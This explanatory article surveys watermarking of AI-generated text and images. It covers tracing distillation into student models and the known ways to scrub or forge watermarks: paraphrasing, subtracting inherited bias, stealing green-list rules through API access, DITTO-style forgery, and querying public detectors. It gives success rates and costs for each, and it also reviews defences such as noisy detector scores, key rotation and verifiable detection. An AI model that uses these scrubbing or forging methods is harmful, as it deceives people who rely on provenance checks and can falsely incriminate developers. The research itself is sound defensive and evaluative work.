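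A test with more access to the model can work with a smaller share of marked text. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) studied a setting where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the changes. When only 2 of 30 participants used marked text, an open-weight test on that text reached p-values as low as 10⁻²⁴. But these two participants' changes stood out, and when the server filtered out unusual changes, the signal disappeared with almost no harm to the model.

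The developer also has to guess which subjects the student learned from the watermarked model. With a one-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected all 100 students trained on one collection of maths problems when it used new problems from that collection. It detected 74% using a different set of competition problems, 14% using GSM8K, 5% using programming tasks and 1% using ordinary chat. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that the student wasn't trained on the model's outputs in subjects the developer didn't check.

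Compressing a student barely affects the test unless it also ruins the student. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, left every student detectable at a 5% false-positive rate. But those runs were very light. They changed the parameters less than a tenth as much as the team's additional training on written examples, so we can't infer much from them about the long reinforcement learning runs at a large laboratory.

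Further training on clean examples did much more damage to detection. After students trained on unmarked programming and science solutions, WM-Basin flagged 3% to 6% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing. The students' scores rose slightly on GSM8K and fell slightly on Math-500, a set of harder problems. Detection seems to have failed because the students' writing style changed, and that style is the only evidence a black-box test can use.

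The open-weight test still caught 92% to 99% of these students when it used the exact solutions they had trained on, but its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points with other text. Chang and colleagues present this as a sign that the watermark stays in the parameters, but they write in their appendix that the result shows memorised solutions rather than a surviving watermark. The appendix's explanation is more convincing. To use this test, a developer would need the rival's parameters and a good record of what the rival had collected.

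All of this can happen even if the student's developers don't know about the watermark, but they can also remove it deliberately. In a study partly carried out at the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Pan and colleagues removed the watermark both before training, by having another model rewrite the teacher's answers, and after training, by counteracting the student's learned preferences as it generated text. With a green-list watermark and a one-token window, the second method raised the p-value on 30,000 tokens from 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to 0.01. The student's benchmark scores stayed within 5% of an untreated student's and were sometimes higher. Suppressing the watermark need not remove the student's knowledge, because the watermark depends only on the last few tokens, while knowledge depends on much more of the text.

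Rewriting reduced performance more in that study, where the most thorough version lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, by 26% to 51%. But the loss seems to depend on which model does the rewriting. When Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite the solutions moderately, WM-Basin's detection rate fell from 100% to between 5% and 33%, and students trained on the rewrites did better at maths than those trained on the originals.

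Training a student on several teachers' outputs weakens the evidence, even if nobody intends it to. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with a green-list watermark and one with SynthID-Text. The p-values were 4 × 10⁻²⁸ and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for students trained on one teacher each, and 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.003 for the student trained on both. With more teachers, the watermarks became even harder to detect, while the student's performance held steady. The Chinese companies that US agencies accuse allegedly mixed teachers in this way, drawing on several American models.

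### What a positive result proves

A very low p-value shows that the suspect model's text is related to the watermark key. Apart from chance, the natural explanation is that the model was trained on text carrying that watermark. The p-value doesn't show who collected the text, how they got it, or whether they broke any rules.

If Anthropic found its watermark in a rival's model, the mark would not show whether the rival had used fake accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller or downloaded a collection of Claude's answers that someone else had posted. People also publish Claude's writing on websites, so any laboratory that gathers training data from the web after August 2026 will pick up some marked text. Someone could also have trained a student model to imitate the watermark and used that model to plant marked text in another company's data.

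WM-Basin's insensitivity offers some protection against false accusations. If it detects nothing when 10% of the relevant training data is marked, a small amount of Claude's text scattered across the web is unlikely to trigger it. A positive result would suggest that the training data included a concentrated source of marked text in the subject tested. That source could still be a public dataset, and a more sensitive test would offer less protection.

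Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that checks 50 models in five subjects runs 250 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. More decoy keys would allow a stricter threshold, but preparing the first 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor. Testing each suspect model then takes less than two hours.

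Watermark tests cannot settle the accusations Anthropic had published by September 2026, because the exchanges the company counted took place before Claude's text carried a watermark. Evidence about those exchanges would have to come from account records.

### Students trained only on scores

A student model can learn from a teacher without seeing any of the teacher's text. If a laboratory uses the teacher's grades as rewards, as DeepSeek could have done with the grades it collected from Claude, the student writes all the training text itself and receives only numbers from the teacher, so a text watermark can't pass to the student.

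*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the watermark in the grades used to train a student model. The grader has a secret list of preferences between equally good ways of answering, such as "So" over "Therefore", or coordinate geometry over a classical proof. When an answer scores at least 60 out of 100 and shows one of these features, the grader adds or subtracts 5 points. Over many rounds of training, the student gradually comes to use the preferred features more often.

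To test a suspect model, the developer gives it new problems, counts how often its correct answers follow the secret list, and subtracts how often they go against it. The developer then compares this score with those of 100 models from the same family that trained without the marked grades. In October, Li and colleagues reported that all eight students they tested that had trained with the marked grades scored above every comparison model, while none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. The marked grades changed the students' ability very little.

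These samples are small. The eight students came from only two pairings of student and grader, and finding no false positives in 40 tests is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%. The experiments also used just four preferences, which allow only 16 different codes, so two companies could easily end up with the same one. Ordinary further training weakened habits of phrasing more than habits of problem-solving. Training aimed at removing the mark reduced its effect from about 15 percentage points to 1.8.

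Honest customers would also receive the altered grades. Five points is a small change, but a business that pays for an impartial grader might object to a hidden bias toward "So".

### Images

Image watermarks survived training less well. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. When a student trains on such pictures, its software usually compresses each one and adds noise, which the student learns to remove. *BitMark* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes the loss of the watermark to these steps. According to *HMARK* (2025), marks hidden in the compressed form of an image also tend to disappear if the student doesn't learn that part of the representation.

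Training on another model's outputs is easier to show for models that build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. BitMark puts a pattern in the bits that make up these pieces, and student models trained on the marked images reliably reproduced it. Developers need the mark to carry over in this way because the original images may no longer be available. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) therefore defines the problem as finding the mark in the student's new images alone.

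By March 2026, a watermark for diffusion models had passed this test as well. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) mixes a fixed secret pattern into the noise each image starts from, and trains a small detector to recognise the pattern's effect on the finished image. The mark was still detectable in images from existing models that had been trained further on marked images. It is harder to know how well such marks would survive in a student trained from scratch, because this is so expensive that the BitMark team trained an existing model further instead.

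## Can attackers remove or forge the watermark?

Scrubbing means altering watermarked text until the detector no longer finds the watermark. It harms people who need to know where a text came from, such as a teacher marking essays or a developer looking for its own output in a rival's training data. Spoofing means producing text that carries a developer's watermark although the developer's model did not write it. The developer may then get the blame for racist abuse or false medical advice. If the watermark also encoded a customer's identity, which Claude's does not, a forgery could incriminate the customer too.

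The easiest way to forge watermarked text is to edit a genuine passage. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in watermarked passages to make them false. About 94% of the results still scored above the usual threshold of z = 4. Another edit changed a passage to describe Alan Turing as an American born in 1950 instead of a British scientist born in 1912, and the score didn't drop. Any watermark that survives small edits has this problem, because one wrong date can make a true passage false. A positive result can show that a model wrote most of the words, but not that it made a particular claim.

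### Stealing the rule

To put someone else's watermark on entirely new text, an attacker needs some idea of which words the key favours. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can learn this through ordinary API access. The attack compares how often each token follows a given context in the watermarked model's answers and in ordinary text, which can come from a different model. If "thin" follows "the soup was" in 30% of the watermarked answers but only 20% of the ordinary ones, the key probably favours it there. Some of these guesses will be wrong, but the detector adds up evidence over hundreds of tokens, so a forgery can succeed despite some mistakes.

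An attacker who guesses which tokens the watermark favours can forge the watermark by making another model use those tokens more often, or remove it by making a paraphrasing program use them less often. The attacker does not learn the secret key in either case.

Collecting 30,000 answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 answers worked nearly as well. Jovanović and colleagues attacked five green-list schemes on two Llama models, using a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They counted a forgery only if GPT-4 also rated the text as good, and a removal only if the paraphrase kept the original meaning. The ranges below cover both models and two sets of prompts for each attack:

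| Scheme | Tokens that decide the green list | Forged | Removed by paraphrasing alone | Removed using the stolen rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | none (one fixed list) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Basic green list | 1 preceding | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 3 preceding and the new token itself | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | 3 preceding | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

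The fifth scheme forbids red tokens outright. Attackers succeeded in forging its watermark 89% to 97% of the time. The team left the scheme out of the removal tests because it made the text so poor.

The main target was SelfHash, which earlier researchers had considered safe from forgery. The paper's main claim is that both attacks succeed more than 80% of the time on average for under $50, and its results support this for SelfHash. The forgeries also worked on text the real model would never have written. The larger Llama model refused every harmful question in the test, yet 87% of the forged answers to such questions were well written and carried its SelfHash watermark.

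### Short and long contexts

Sum was the hardest scheme in the table to forge and the easiest to remove by paraphrasing. Both results follow from how many preceding tokens determine its green list.

Suppose a model wrote "The soup was thin but the bread was good", and someone changes "thin" to "watery". If each word is one token and the context is one token long, the change affects two positions. "Watery" may not be green after "was", and the list for "but" now depends on "watery". The rest of the sentence still counts as evidence of the watermark. With a four-token context, "watery" also affects the lists for "the", "bread" and the second "was", so five tokens are now no more likely than chance to be green.

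A 200-token passage that is 80% green has z = 8.5 when γ is 0.5. If an editor replaces every fifth token, z falls to about 5.1 with a one-token context, which is still above the threshold of 4. With a four-token context, the same edits return every token's chance of being green to 50%, and z drops to around 0.

But a short context is much easier to learn. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token contexts and about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token ones. The 30,000 answers in the stealing experiment contained at most 24 million tokens, so each one-token context would appear at most 480 times on average, while most four-token contexts would never appear.

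SelfHash was meant to resist both removal and forgery. Its window covers four tokens, including the new one, but the green list depends only on the new token and whichever token in the window has the lowest hash value. Most edits therefore leave the list unchanged, but this also creates patterns that repeat often enough for an attacker to learn. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that developers cannot trade resistance to forgery for resistance to removal, because an attacker who has learned a scheme's rule can use it to forge or remove the watermark.

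*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) proposed SEEK, a scheme that uses the last six tokens but tolerates changes to them. It sorts these tokens into six numbered classes by their hash values, and separately divides the vocabulary into six numbered groups. The green list within group 3 depends only on whether a class-3 token appears among the last six. If three of those tokens belong to class 3, an editor would have to replace all three to change that group's list. Replacing a single token changes the lists of at most two groups.

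In these experiments, the stealing attack forged the four-token SelfHash watermark 85% to 95% of the time, but SEEK only 7% to 18%. Much of this improvement comes from SEEK's longer window, since a six-token version of SelfHash was forged only 10% to 31% of the time. SEEK's main advantage is combining the longer window with better resistance to paraphrasing. After ChatGPT rewrote the text, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate found SEEK's watermark in 69% to 86% of passages, compared with 59% to 74% for the four-token SelfHash and 50% to 60% for the six-token version. Heavier paraphrasing reduced SEEK's detection rate to between 37% and 53%.

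SEEK may be easier to forge than these results suggest. Each of its six groups has only two possible green lists, so an attacker has only twelve to learn. Shen and colleagues tested general-purpose attacks, but an attack designed around this structure might need far less data.

### Forging from a student model

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, forged a teacher model's watermark by using the one a student model inherits from its training data. They trained a small model on watermarked answers and measured how the training had changed its scores for the next token, both overall and after particular contexts. Averaging these changes over many texts cancels out much of what the student learned about individual subjects and leaves mostly the watermark's bias. They then added this bias to an unmarked model, whereas Pan and colleagues had subtracted it to remove an inherited watermark.

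With a green-list watermark and a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher, the detector flagged forged texts more often than the teacher's own: 97% versus 74% for book reports, and 75% versus 61% for creative writing. The detector also flagged 3% of unmarked book reports and 7% of unmarked creative writing, above its intended false-positive rate of 0.1%, but this explains only a small part of the result.

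For SynthID-Text with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, 80% of forged creative writing passed as genuine, but only 8% of forged book reports did. An and colleagues say DITTO has a "universal ability" to imitate such biases, but their book-report result contradicts this. The attack also weakened when the teacher and student came from different model families, with 35% to 42% of the forgeries passing.

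DITTO shows that the same property that exposes distillation can also enable forgery. A laboratory that distils a watermarked model already has the data it needs to forge the watermark, probably far more than the 10,000 answers An and colleagues collected. A longer context would make forgery harder but would also weaken the trace that identifies the copy.

A context of three tokens might still be a useful middle ground. It could leave a trace that the developer can detect but a forger can't exploit, because the developer can combine thousands of a student's answers into one test, whereas each forged text has to pass on its own. DITTO did not test this.

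### Rewriting the text

Someone who only wants to remove a watermark may not need to learn anything about it. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested common edits on SynthID-Text using 100 prompts. The detector's average score was 0.563 for watermarked text and 0.501 for unmarked text. Translating the watermarked text into French, German or Spanish and back lowered its score to about 0.53, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.510.

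Ng and colleagues report that even their most successful edit removed the watermark from only 14% of texts. But they counted it as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, and about half of all unmarked texts score higher than that. A detector that flags 1% of unmarked texts would need a threshold of about 0.522, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. It would miss about a third of the translated texts and nine in ten of the texts with synonyms swapped in. Swapping in synonyms raised the number of grammatical errors from about 2 to 24 per text, while translation barely changed it.

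Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every such attack. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark survives only specified changes, such as edits to a few words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

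- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make random small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker changes a short piece of the text, keeps the change if the quality hasn't fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is effectively a random choice from all the good answers and no longer depends on the key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any unmarked text. This works because a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of all good answers.

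The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide that a model wrote an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

The attack fails on questions with only one good answer, but those answers can't carry a watermark anyway. The assumption that small changes connect all the good answers is more doubtful. For example, a long proof may have several valid versions, but every intermediate step between them may be a broken proof. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the number of steps will be practical.

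In tests on Llama-2-7B, the attack reduced the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the basic green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts on average, but that average covers only successful attacks, which could understate the loss of quality. The small model that made the changes wrote far worse than Llama when used alone, so the attack depended on rejecting bad changes rather than on having another model that wrote well.

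Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weak watermarks can still make misuse more expensive or inconvenient. A spammer may not bother to edit each message hundreds of times, and someone cheating on an essay might find it easier to write it than to check every change. This deterrent is weaker against distillation because, as Chang and colleagues found, an automatic rewrite can hide most of the watermark's trace without making the student model worse.

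### What a detector gives away

An attacker can learn a watermark's rule much faster from a public detector than from a collection of the model's answers. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can change a word and see whether the score rises. Log-probabilities, which helped Carlini and colleagues recover a model's last layer, are also useful here because they show which other words would fit. If the API returns the five most likely tokens and half the vocabulary is green, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five is red.

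Pang and colleagues used these two sources of information to remove a green-list watermark from Llama-2-7B text in every test, with about 2.4 detector queries per token. Forging it took about 3 queries per token and succeeded 98% of the time. For a 200-token passage, that comes to fewer than 600 queries. A detector that returns only yes or no reveals less, but a forger can still use it to discard failed attempts. In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, keeping the best of five forgeries raised the success rate to almost 100%.

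Developers can make the detector less informative by adding noise to its score. The noise has to be the same each time someone resubmits the same text, or an attacker could average it away. In Pang and colleagues' tests, adding noise reduced the success rate of forgeries from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. It helped less against removal, because an attacker who picks among plausible words almost at random still weakens the watermark.

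Another defence is to switch between several keys, so that the patterns in a collection of answers blur together. With one key, the stealing attack forged the watermark 91% of the time. Three keys reduced this to 13%, and more than seven reduced it to almost zero. But an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and average the next words over the different keys, which approximates the model's unmarked probabilities. This removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven. Switching keys would presumably also weaken the trace in a distilled student, because its training data would mix the patterns from different keys.

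The simplest protection is to restrict who can use the detector. Laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The drawback is that outsiders usually have to show the company their text and trust its answer, even if the company has an interest in the result.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user check text for a watermark without revealing the text to the company or relying on the company's honesty. The user's software disguises each token and its context before sending them, and the company returns its results with a cryptographic proof that it used the key it had committed to. VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token passages and wrongly flagged 6 of a million unmarked ones. But the user learns whether each token is green and can use this to forge the watermark. Luan and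 colleagues did this successfully against all three green-list detectors they tested.

A publicly verifiable watermark avoids that leak by hiding a digital signature in the text. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. The design that both Luan and Ng tested needs about 1,000 tokens, far more than many answers contain. Every kind of edit that Ng and colleagues tried, including swapping a few neighbouring words, destroyed the watermark in every text. The watermark also reduced the score of the small Qwen model that Luan and colleagues used from 81% to 1% on school-level maths problems.
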